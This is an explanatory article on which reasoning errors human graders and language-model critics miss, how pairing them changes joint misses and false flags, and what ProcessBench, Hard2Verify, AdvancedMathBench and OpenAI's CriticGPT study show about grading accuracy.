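# Which reasoning errors human graders and language-model critics each miss, and what happens when they are paired

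## How two graders' misses and false flags combine

Developers of language models need to check written reasoning, such as solutions to mathematics problems, proofs and computer code. The checker may be a person or another language model, and developers often use one of each, hoping that the pair will miss fewer errors than either would alone. A *grader* is any person or model that judges whether a solution, or one step of it, is correct. A *critic* is a language model that reads a problem and an answer and writes a description of any errors it finds. How well pairing works depends on which errors each checker misses and how many sound steps each wrongly marks as faulty.

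The results of much of this checking are used directly in training. A *process reward model* learns to score each step of a solution from *step labels*, which mark whether a step is correct. In the usual method, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, each step has one label at its end (correct, neutral or incorrect), and the model is trained to predict the label at that point. Developers then use the scores to reward another model during its training, or to choose among candidate solutions when that model is in use.

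To produce preference data, people compare whole answers from an assistant. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that this pushes the assistant towards what raters endorse, which sometimes includes things they would reject on reflection. So if a rater passes a proof with a broken step, training can reward the broken step. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* about raters under time pressure, whose mistakes end up in the trained system.

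People wrote the step labels behind *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the OpenAI work that set off much of the later interest in process reward models. The labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. They marked a step neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. (Read literally, "negative" covers a bit more than "wrong": a correct step with a computation that is hard to verify would also get it.)

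Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that labelling of this kind is hard to scale. A common substitute is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and score the step by how often it reaches the right answer. This takes a lot of computation, and the score can fail to reflect whether the step is correct. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) finds that automatic labels can still be worse than human annotation or a language model's direct judgment, although filtering by consensus helps.

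Some recent projects therefore let a program or a model write the labels and have people audit some of them. *PRO-Step* (2026) compared hand labels for 50 solution attempts with the model's labels and reports 84% agreement. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people reviewed 450 automatic step labels and corrected 46 of them, about 10%. Neither figure measures the errors that both the person and the machine missed, because an audit counts those as agreement.

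Researchers began using language-model critics as answers became harder to judge. According to Shah and colleagues, when a rater cannot reliably evaluate an answer alone, it is natural to show the rater a critique that points out possible mistakes. The best-known example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, which critiques computer code.

### One wrong step, reported twice

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, a test set of solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step, print a short example. The problem asks for the integer *n* from 0 to 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. A small language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote a solution that runs, in condensed form:

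- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos (180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos (−28°).
- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos (−28°) = cos 28°.

Step 2 is wrong. The true identity has a minus sign, cos (180° − θ) = −cos θ, and the right answer is 152.

The human label for this solution is 2, the step where the first error occurs, with no reason or error type. The critic QwQ-32B-Preview also answered 2, but after several paragraphs of working. It accepted steps 0 and 1, went back and forth over the symmetry claim, and then tested the claim on 30°. The identity fails because cos 150° is −√3/2 and cos 30° is √3/2, and the critic supplied the correct one. A person who knows some trigonometry can confirm that comment in seconds, but someone given only the human label would have to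 repeat the whole check.

Step 3 is hard to label because it follows properly from step 2 but carries the mistake forward. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of such later steps debatable, so they ask only for the earliest error. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) puts such steps in a separate category, accumulation errors.

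### Types of error

Researchers' schemes for sorting reasoning errors only partly overlap. Six types cover most of what they have measured. The examples are made up, except for the misused concept, which is step 2 above, and the calculation, which comes from *FG-PRM* (2024).

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation | Arithmetic or algebra gives the wrong result | 45 + 15 = 70 |
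| Invalid inference | The conclusion does not follow from what came before | All multiples of 4 are even; *n* is even; so *n* is a multiple of 4 |
| Misused concept | A theorem, formula or notion is false as stated or does not apply | cos θ = cos (180° − θ) |
| Missing premise or case | The argument needs a condition or a case that it never treats | Dividing both sides by *x* without considering *x* = 0 |
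| Contradiction | Two steps cannot both be true | *n* is odd in step 2 and even in step 5 |
| Invented fact | A claim has no basis in the problem or conflicts with established knowledge | Using a side length that the problem never gave |

Papers draw the boundaries between error types differently. The instructions in *FG-PRM* for planting errors in solutions classify using the formula for a circle's perimeter when the problem asks for its area as a calculation error, though many people would call it a misused concept. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains* classifies a step that picks up the wrong value of a variable from earlier as a logical inconsistency, not a mathematical error. *PRMBench* (2025) has separate types for missing conditions, contradictions between steps and statements that go against established theory, and *LSR-Ben* (2026) further divides false material into knowledge-based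 and factual errors.

Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators four categories of error (mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness) but judged classifying the errors intractable, so they did not ask the annotators to do it. Researchers who report results by type mostly either use *inserted errors*, which they add to correct solutions so that they know the type in advance, or classify natural errors afterwards and accept some arbitrariness.

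### Misses and joint misses

Researchers score a grader by comparing its verdicts with a *reference label*, the verdict they treat as true. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the grader reports, and the errors it doesn't report are its *misses*. *Precision* is the share of its reports that are real errors, and its other reports are *false flags*. Mistakes in the reference label can make these measures wrong. For example, if the people who wrote the label overlooked an error, researchers count a grader's correct report of that error as a false flag.

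For each real error, either both graders report it, only the human does, only the model does, or neither does. The human's miss rate is *h*, the model's is *m*, and the joint miss rate, the share of real errors that neither reports, is *j*.

| | Model catches | Model misses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Human catches** | 1 − *h* − *m* + *j* | *m* − *j* | 1 − *h* |
| **Human misses** | *h* − *j* | *j* | *h* |
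| **Total** | 1 − *m* | *m* | 1 |

It is tempting to multiply. Two graders who each miss 35% of errors would then both miss about 12%. This holds only if their misses are independent, and there is little reason to expect that when some errors are harder to see than others. In general

*j* = *h* × *m* + covariance.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this formula to doctors who read breast X-rays with software that highlights suspicious features. The doctor and the software each have some probability of missing the signs of cancer on a given X-ray. The covariance of these probabilities is positive if the X-rays that are hard for the doctor tend to be hard for the software too, and negative if the software tends to do well where the doctor does badly. It can be large and positive even when the two work in complete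 isolation, because the same X-rays can be hard for both. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* explains shared failures in engineered systems with redundant parts in the same way.

The errors both graders miss are among those each one misses, so the joint miss rate *j* cannot exceed the smaller of *h* and *m*. The covariance therefore cannot exceed the smaller rate minus the product of the two rates. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* also gives this bound. If each grader misses 35% of errors, *j* can be anywhere from 0 to 35%. Separate studies of people and models cannot narrow that range unless they break the misses down by kind of error.

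A small example shows how much the breakdown matters. Suppose that errors come in two types, A and B, equally common, and that misses are independent within each type. In the overlapping pair both graders find type A hard. In the complementary pair the model's rates are reversed. (*Complementary* graders are those whose misses fall on different errors, so that together they miss fewer than either alone.)

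| | Type A | Type B | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human misses, in both pairs | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Model misses, overlapping pair | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| **Both miss, overlapping pair** | 36% | 1% | **18.5%** |
| Model misses, complementary pair | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| **Both miss, complementary pair** | 6% | 6% | **6%** |

The product of the two graders' overall miss rates is 12.25% in both pairs. The covariance adds 6.25 points in the overlapping pair, so both graders miss 18.5% of errors, and subtracts 6.25 points in the complementary pair, so both miss 6%. A developer who looked only at each grader's overall accuracy could not tell that the overlapping pair lets through about three times as many errors.

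Shi and colleagues measured how often people and models make errors on the same questions, using 3,957 questions from eight datasets related to AI safety. Committees of three human raters were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Both were wrong on 22.0%, compared with the 13.0% expected if their errors had been independent. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models and at 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so a person complements a model better than a second model does.

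By the same measure, the overlapping pair in the example has a correlation of only 0.27, so real people and models shared more of their errors than the pessimistic half of the example assumes. This comparison calls for some caution because only one of the eight datasets consisted of reasoning problems, while the others included questions about facts, values and deceptive behaviour. "Wrong" there also covers both misses and false flags.

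### Reporting what either flags, or only what both flag

When two graders judge the same steps separately, the simplest ways to combine their verdicts are to report a step if either grader flags it, or only if both do. Doctors face the same choice with pairs of diagnostic tests, and they call the first rule "believe the positive" and the second "believe the negative" (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*).

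The either rule misses only the errors that both graders miss, so its recall is 1 − *j*. That is 94% for the complementary pair and 81.5% for the overlapping pair, up from 65% for a single grader. But the rule also keeps both graders' false flags. For example, a set of 100 steps might contain 20 flawed steps and 80 sound ones. If the human wrongly flags 5% of the sound steps and the model 15%, independently, the human raises 4 false flags and the model 12. They both flag 0.6 sound steps on average, so the either rule produces 4 + 12 − 0.6 = 15.4 false flags.

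| | Errors reported (of 20) | False flags (of 80) | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human alone | 13 | 4 | 65% | 76% |
| Model alone | 13 | 12 | 65% | 52% |
| Either flags, complementary pair | 18.8 | 15.4 | 94% | 55% |
| Either flags, overlapping pair | 16.3 | 15.4 | 81.5% | 51% |
| Both flag, complementary pair | 7.2 | 0.6 | 36% | 92% |
| Both flag, overlapping pair | 9.7 | 0.6 | 48.5% | 94% |

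Adding the model under the either rule produces 11.4 more false flags than the human alone. In the complementary pair it also catches 5.8 more real errors, which is about two false flags per extra catch. In the overlapping pair the ratio is about three and a half. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to check a flag and how much harm a missed error does. For a security hole in published code, two false flags per catch seems worthwhile. For step labels that go into training without another check, it may well not be, because each false flag trains the reward model to penalize a correct step.

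Reporting an error only when both graders flag it produces very few false flags but misses most of the errors. Complementarity lowers recall under this rule because graders who notice different things seldom flag the same error. The complementary pair reports 36% of the errors, compared with 48.5% for the overlapping pair. Recall under this rule can never be higher than that of the weaker grader alone.

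False flags can also be correlated. If the model also flags every sound step that the human wrongly flags, the either rule yields 12 false flags instead of 15.4, and its precision in the complementary pair rises to 61%. The ideal partners for the either rule therefore miss different errors but wrongly flag the same sound steps. Under the both rule, the same overlap raises the number of false flags from 0.6 to 4 and lowers precision, the rule's main attraction, from 92% to 64%.

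Precision depends heavily on how common errors are, while recall stays the same as long as the graders behave the same way. If 5 steps in 100 are flawed instead of 20, precision is 41% for the human alone and about 20% for the complementary pair under the either rule. Strigini and colleagues warn that cancers are far more common in medical trials than in ordinary screening, where the rate is less than 1%, and that this may also change how the readers behave. Test sets for graders usually contain many errors too, so precision measured on them will be higher than on mostly sound work.

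Fanshawe and colleagues describe a case in which patients took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught 9 of 10 cancers, and under independence the either rule should have raised recall to 99%. But both tests missed the same cancer, so recall stayed at 90%, while 48 more of the 1,299 patients without cancer got a false alarm. Ten cancers are too few to settle much, but one would expect this pattern from using the same test twice, and running one critic twice over a solution carries the same risk.

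Tests that respond to different things can show the opposite pattern. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of COVID-19. A PCR test detects the infection while it lasts, but an antibody test may turn positive only weeks later, when the virus has often gone.

### When the person reads the machine's report first

Both rules assume that the graders work separately and that someone merges their verdicts mechanically. In practice, a person often reads the critic's comments before making the final decision. The comments can change what the person notices, for better or worse, so the joint-miss formula for separate graders no longer applies.

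Strigini and colleagues handle this situation with a different split, based on whether the machine caught the problem. The reader's overall miss rate is the average of the rates for problems the machine caught and problems it missed, weighted by how often each occurs. Their example uses invented numbers that they consider realistic in size. On easy cases, the machine misses 7%, and the reader misses 14% of those the machine caught and 18% of those it missed. On difficult cases, the machine misses 41%, and the reader misses 40% of those the machine caught and 90% of those it missed. With nine easy cases for every difficult one, the reader misses 18.9% overall.

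Cutting the machine's misses on easy cases to a tenth of their current rate would lower the reader's overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, although easy cases make up nine tenths of the total. The same improvement on difficult cases would lower it to 17.1%. The effect depends on the gap between the reader's miss rates when the machine misses a case and when it catches it, which is 4 percentage points on easy cases and 50 on difficult ones. Even with a machine that never missed anything, the reader would still miss 16.6%, since people sometimes dismiss a correct warning, and only a change in the reader could lower that figure further. Strigini and colleagues warn that a large gap can have two explanations. The reader may be relying on the machine, or the class may mix easier cases that both get right with harder ones that both get wrong, in which case the machine's advice has no effect.

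## Finding the first wrong step: what ProcessBench shows

Many researchers use ProcessBench to measure the errors a grader misses in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team released it in December 2024. The cosine example above is one of its 3,400 solutions, all written by language models.

The problems come from four existing collections. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accounts for 400 of the solutions. MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which contain competition and olympiad problems, account for 1,000 each. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. For each collection, Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Some models wrote many short paragraphs and others a few long ones, so the researchers used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to re-divide all the solutions into steps of similar size.

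A grader gets a problem and the numbered steps of a solution, and has to return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. If the first error is at step 2 and the grader answers 3, it gets no credit.

### How the experts made the labels

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam and a tutorial. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, which made them slower and their labels worse. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions and answers, but told them to check every step.

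Three experts first labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth joined, and then a fifth if necessary, until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. About 30% of solutions were removed during annotation.

ProcessBench also excludes the few solutions (under 1%) in which the experts found no error but the final answer was wrong. Unless the reference answer was mistaken, at least three experts accepted a faulty argument in each case, even though they had the reference solution. Most of these solutions were to olympiad-level problems.

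| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First three experts agreed, flawed solutions | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three experts agreed, sound solutions | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| Solutions with a correct final answer that contain a wrong step | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

Experts agree less often on flawed solutions than on sound ones, partly because they must agree on which step is the first wrong one as well as on whether the solution fails. The agreement figures leave out the discarded solutions. If those count as disagreements, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of all the solutions they labelled.

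The last row of the table gives what is probably the best-known result from ProcessBench: more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer contain a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues conclude that training a model only on whether its final answers are correct has a basic weakness on hard problems, since it would reward all of these solutions. The solutions came from open models from 2024, so the exact percentage may not hold for newer ones.

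### Scores on flawed and on sound solutions

Each grader gets two accuracies. The first is the share of flawed solutions for which it names the right step, and the second is the share of sound solutions for which it answers −1. Zheng and colleagues combine them into a score that they call F1, which is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × (flawed accuracy) × (sound accuracy) / (flawed accuracy + sound accuracy)

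For example, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored 19.5% on flawed OlympiadBench solutions and 97.3% on sound ones. The ordinary average is 58.4%, which looks respectable for a grader that fails to locate four errors in five. The F1 is 2 × 19.5 × 97.3 / 116.8 = 32.5. A grader that always answers −1 gets an F1 of zero. (Elsewhere "F1" usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is a different quantity.)

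These are some of the original results, in per cent, for the easiest and hardest collections. The first three graders are process reward models, and the other four are general language models that Zheng and colleagues prompted to act as critics.

| Grader | GSM8K flawed | GSM8K sound | Omni-MATH flawed | Omni-MATH sound | Average F1, all four collections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 32.4 | 91.7 | 14.2 | 73.0 | 31.5 |
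| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 82.9 | 14.0 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.8 | 96.9 | 36.6 | 90.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 91.2 | 45.2 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 | 95.3 | 55.7 | 68.0 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 | 97.9 | 74.8 | 91.7 | 87.9 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct have almost the same average F1, but their results on Omni-MATH differ. GPT-4o locates more of the errors and wrongly flags about a third of the sound solutions, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrongly flags only 9%. Someone choosing a model to pair with a human grader would need to know its accuracy on flawed and sound solutions separately, because average F1 doesn't show how many false flags the grader would have to check.

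Process reward models did badly on the harder problems. The best of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, was trained on step labels written by people, while Math-Shepherd was trained on automatic labels based on sampled completions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes such automatic labels as highly sensitive to how the completions are sampled. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still finds real step annotations particularly important for ProcessBench, and reports a very low F1 for a model trained on pseudo-labels.

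The comparison among critics slightly favours the open models, because their scores come from a majority vote over eight answers, whereas GPT-4o and o1-mini answered once. The vote matters a lot for QwQ-32B-Preview, which gets only 29.5% of flawed and 41.9% of sound Omni-MATH solutions right when it answers once. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports a smaller gain from voting for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from 33.9% to 40.8% on flawed Omni-MATH solutions and from 75.5% to 81.3% on sound ones. So some of a critic's mistakes are random, and voting removes them. A second, different grader is most useful for the mistakes that remain.

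### A wrong location is not always a miss

Subtracting a grader's accuracy on flawed solutions from 100% overstates its miss rate, because the remainder includes cases where the grader saw that something was wrong but named the wrong step. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) break down the results of a process reward model that judges each step without seeing the later ones. It located the first error in 49.2% of cases, missed the error in 13.2% and named the wrong step in 37.6%, almost three times as often as it missed the error.

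Zhang and colleagues' own model also reads the steps after the one it is judging, which cut misplaced flags to 15.7%. They attribute much of the improvement to better handling of detours. A solution may try something that looks wrong and use it productively later, and a grader that stops reading at the detour reports it as the first error.

If an error begins at step 3, ProcessBench gives the same score to a critic that flags it at step 5 and a critic that reports no error. But a comment on step 5 may still lead a person reading it to the problem, while silence will not.

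### Newer models and harder problems

GPRM-14B, the largest version of Zhang and colleagues' model, has an average F1 of 75.8 on ProcessBench, almost 20 points above the best process reward model in the original results. It locates the first error in 72.5% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions, close to o1-mini's 74.8%, but accepts only 78.3% of sound ones, against o1-mini's 91.7%. Oddly, it does worse on flawed solutions to grade-school problems (62.3%) than on flawed solutions to olympiad-level ones.

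o1-mini still has the highest score in their comparison. The only proprietary models there are o1-mini and GPT-4o, both from 2024, so it gives little idea of what the strongest current models can do. Harder tests give a better one.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same first-error task to 80 problems, most of them requiring a proof or another open-ended answer, from recent olympiads and similar contests. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. A solution took about 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, and each label went through three rounds of review. The annotators had the official solutions and could also use the internet, computer algebra and language models.

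*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers university mathematics. Experts with doctoral-level training judged 888 model-written proofs, ranging from undergraduate to qualifying-exam level. The scores below are for accepting or rejecting a whole proof, so they are not comparable with the first-error scores from Hard2Verify.

| Grader | Test | Flawed | Sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
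| GPT-5 | Hard2Verify, first error | 62.7% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hard2Verify, first error | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Hard2Verify, first error | 25.9% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Hard2Verify, first error | 1.3% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | AdvancedMathBench, verdict only | 73.3% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AdvancedMathBench, verdict only | 70.6% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AdvancedMathBench, verdict only | 49.0% | 94.0% |
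| Claude Opus 4.8 | AdvancedMathBench, verdict only | 37.9% | 96.4% |

A good ProcessBench score was a poor predictor of performance on harder material. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from an average F1 of 58.0 to 2.5 because it marked nearly everything as correct. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, fell from 78.3 to 37.3. Across 23 critics, Pandit and colleagues find that as critics get weaker, their accuracy on wrong steps drops towards zero and their accuracy on sound steps rises towards 100%, so a weak critic paired with a human grader will rarely flag an error.

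The critics' percentages are consistent with a split of 158 flawed solutions and 42 sound ones. Each sound solution therefore accounts for more than two percentage points, so small differences in the column for sound solutions mean very little.

GPT-5's results also show that much of the difficulty lies in naming the exact step. Asked for a verdict on every step, it marked at least one step as wrong in 93.7% of the flawed solutions and 14.3% of the sound ones, but it named the right first error in only 62.7% of the flawed solutions. Results also depend on how the question is asked. When Pandit and colleagues took the first error from the step-by-step verdicts instead of asking for it directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 52.5 to 62.8, though several weaker models got worse.

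Extra attempts did not help here as they had on ProcessBench. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick answers from gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, was hardly better than one answer on the step-by-step task, while letting the same model reason for longer raised its F1 from 59.7 to 70.9. Applying the either rule to repeated runs of one grader does raise recall. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran GPT-5.4 mini up to eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught around 90% of the wrong steps, but false flags increased with every added run.

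The AdvancedMathBench scores are for deliberately difficult proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a verifying model had given inconsistent verdicts and dropped the trivially easy ones. They also checked whether the graders' reasons matched the experts'. Under this stricter standard, average accuracy on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points, and GPT-5.5's fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. So some correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation, which would mislead a person who relied on it.

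Kong and colleagues also object to first-error labels in principle. Model-written proofs often contain a small slip, such as a notation mistake, before the flaw that invalidates the argument. A test that labels only the earliest error marks the slip and leaves the flaw unlabeled. Their experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones. This seems right for long proofs, where a reader mainly wants to know whether the result stands. For short calculations, where almost any error makes the answer wrong, labeling the earliest one is reasonable.

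### What one expert would have scored

ProcessBench has no score for human graders. The experts made the labels, so nobody tested the experts against them. The experts also worked with the reference solutions, so their verdicts would not show how well a person performs unaided. The agreement figures, however, allow a rough estimate of how often a single expert matched the final label.

If the first three experts agreed, all of them matched it. If the fourth settled the matter, one of the first three had given a different answer, so an expert picked from those three matched with probability 2/3. If it took a fifth, two of the first four had differed, and the probability is 1/2. For flawed Omni-MATH solutions this gives

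47.8% + 25.6% × 2/3 + 26.6% × 1/2 = 78.2%.

The same calculation for the other collections gives figures surprisingly close to o1-mini's.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One expert, flawed solutions (estimated) | 87% | 84% | 80% | 78% |
| o1-mini, flawed solutions | 89% | 84% | 80% | 75% |
| One expert, sound solutions (estimated) | 99% | 97% | 94% | 92% |
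| o1-mini, sound solutions | 98% | 95% | 96% | 92% |

The experts' estimated score is inflated because they had the reference solutions and their own votes helped decide the label. o1-mini had neither advantage. An expert working without the solution might well have scored below o1-mini, but this is inferred from agreement statistics, not measured.

These figures also don't show whether the experts and o1-mini failed on the same solutions, which determines the joint miss rate. The experts' individual verdicts could help answer that, but the cosine example has only the final label. There is no breakdown by error type either.

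A solution is kept only if at least three experts agree on its label. When five experts split between only two answers, one answer always gets at least three votes, so every discarded solution drew at least three different answers. These solutions probably include many of the hardest to judge. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding them could bias the set, but add that such problems may have been too difficult for their annotators.

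ProcessBench keeps solutions on which the experts split between two labels, and it uses the majority label. Suppose a solution reaches the correct final answer through a subtle error, and each expert has a one-in-three chance of seeing the error and otherwise marks the solution as sound. The final label will then be "sound" about 79% of the time. In those cases, ProcessBench counts it as a false alarm when a critic finds the error.

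Of the 241 Omni-MATH solutions labelled "sound", about 20% had a step marked wrong by at least one expert, and 6% had two experts who marked a step wrong. Some of those experts were presumably mistaken, but some may have been right. o1-mini flagged about 20 of the 241 solutions, and ProcessBench counts all of those flags as mistakes. A model's score therefore falls when it flags a real error that most experts missed, so ProcessBench cannot be used to identify the errors for which a critic would help people most.

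### Other sources of reference labels

Inserted errors avoid this problem because their labels don't depend on anyone noticing them, so the set can include errors that every expert would overlook. PRMBench uses inserted errors, and Zhang and colleagues train their model on them.

Pandit and colleagues object that inserted errors may not resemble the ones that models make naturally. An edit can also clash with the surrounding steps, which come from the correct version, and this gives a grader an extra clue. A set of inserted errors can contain only the kinds that someone thought of inserting, so high recall on it may not carry over to natural errors. OpenAI's tests of CriticGPT used both inserted bugs and natural ones that people had caught.

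Barkallah and colleagues took error labels from mathematics papers that their authors later corrected. Comments on revised versions often name the faulty lemma or theorem, and the team used them to identify 109 errors in 100 papers. The authors had overlooked all of these errors when they first posted the papers, so the set leans towards errors that people miss, unlike consensus labels, which favour errors that most experts see.

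The main bias in the labels is that they are incomplete. A paper may contain other errors that its authors never found or mentioned, and a grader that reports one is marked as raising a false positive, so Barkallah and colleagues treat their precision figures as lower bounds. The labels also give only the error's location, so a grader that objects to the right lemma for the wrong reason still gets credit.

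A second set, built from mathematicians' referee reports on AI-written proofs, gives the reasons for errors as well as their locations. It leaves out one of the four AI systems, whose proofs each contained many errors. It also keeps only proofs on which the referees agreed, so, like ProcessBench, it omits disputed cases. These exclusions reduced the set from 39 proofs to 16, containing 24 errors in total.

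Another method, which takes less human work, is to have models label first and people review. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, had two models from different companies label every step, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed. Two people also checked a random sample of 200 solutions on which the models agreed completely, and they agreed with each other on more than 95% of the error positions.

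Outside that sample, any error that both models missed was labelled "correct" without a person checking it. Zhao and colleagues chose models with different architectures to make shared mistakes less likely. Some probably remain, though, because Sonnet and Gemini, which also come from different companies, shared many errors in Shi and colleagues' study. A later critic that makes the same mistakes as the two labelling models would be scored as correct on those steps.

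## Errors that human graders pass and critics catch

Deliberately inserted errors can show what people overlook, which ProcessBench's labels cannot. OpenAI paid programmers to hide bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compares how many of these bugs were found by other programmers and by CriticGPT, a critic built from GPT-4.

CriticGPT followed OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), in which models described flaws in summaries. CriticGPT is now old and reviewed short pieces of code, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. The experiment is still worth examining in detail because few later studies gave people and models the same known errors.

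### How OpenAI built and tested CriticGPT

To make most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had just found it in a code review. In one example, a function was meant to return *n* separate empty lists, but the contractor changed it to repeat a single empty list *n* times. The output looks the same when printed, but adding an item to one list now adds it to all of them.

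A critic then wrote several critiques of the altered code, and the same contractor compared three of them with their own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it left out any severe problem, whether it contained a *nitpick* (a true remark too minor to affect correctness) or a *hallucinated bug* (a reported problem that doesn't exist), and how good it was overall. Because the contractor had inserted the bug, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

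OpenAI trained a reward model on the overall rankings and then trained the critic against it. When CriticGPT was in use, a search procedure also produced 28 candidate critiques of each answer and chose among them by

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages commented on.

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. At the usual setting, CriticGPT commented on an average of four passages.

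The human critiques came from contractors in the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, who reviewed code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. Contractors then compared human and model critiques side by side and rated them without knowing who or what had written them. Nobody rated their own.

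CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Ordinary ChatGPT also did when prompted for a critique, so CriticGPT's special training cannot be the whole explanation. The contractors appear to have caught about a quarter of the bugs and CriticGPT more than three quarters, but these are estimates from a bar chart in which McAleese and colleagues did not print the values.

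With those rates, the share of bugs that both the contractors and CriticGPT missed could be anywhere from 0 to 25%, so the contractors may have found every bug that CriticGPT missed, or none of them.

McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform the models, but that these contractors were representative of the ones whose labels OpenAI used in practice. That makes them the relevant group for studying which errors get into training data.

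### Why the contractors missed bugs

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and give three reasons for the shortfall, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked domain knowledge, and some bugs were very hard to spot. The ranking is the researchers' judgment. Each reason would lead graders to miss a different kind of bug, but they do not report catch rates by type of bug.

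Making fewer comments matters because the main score depended on whether a review mentioned one particular bug. A contractor who found a different real problem and stopped there got no credit for it. Across the critics too, critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. If people miss bugs mainly because their reviews are short, they should miss errors of any type that don't stand out, such as a second bug in an answer that already has an obvious one, a calculation slip in a routine line, or a missing case in a function that works on normal input. A study of teaching assistants, described in a later section, fits this account, since its graders disagreed mostly because one had missed an error.

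Gaps in domain knowledge should produce a narrower set of misses. The contractors sometimes didn't know the Python library the code used. This would lead them to overlook misused concepts and invented facts, such as a call to a function that does something slightly different from what the code assumes. Careful reading doesn't help much with these errors because the code is internally consistent. The contractors could look things up, but they first had to suspect that something was wrong.

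CriticGPT's best-known catch is an error of this kind, in a function ChatGPT wrote to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's full path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around the check by giving another directory a similar name. A file in "/safedir-old", for instance, would pass. The line looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know this trap. The equivalent in a proof would be a theorem with a condition the grader has never learned, though this extension from code to mathematics is an inference.

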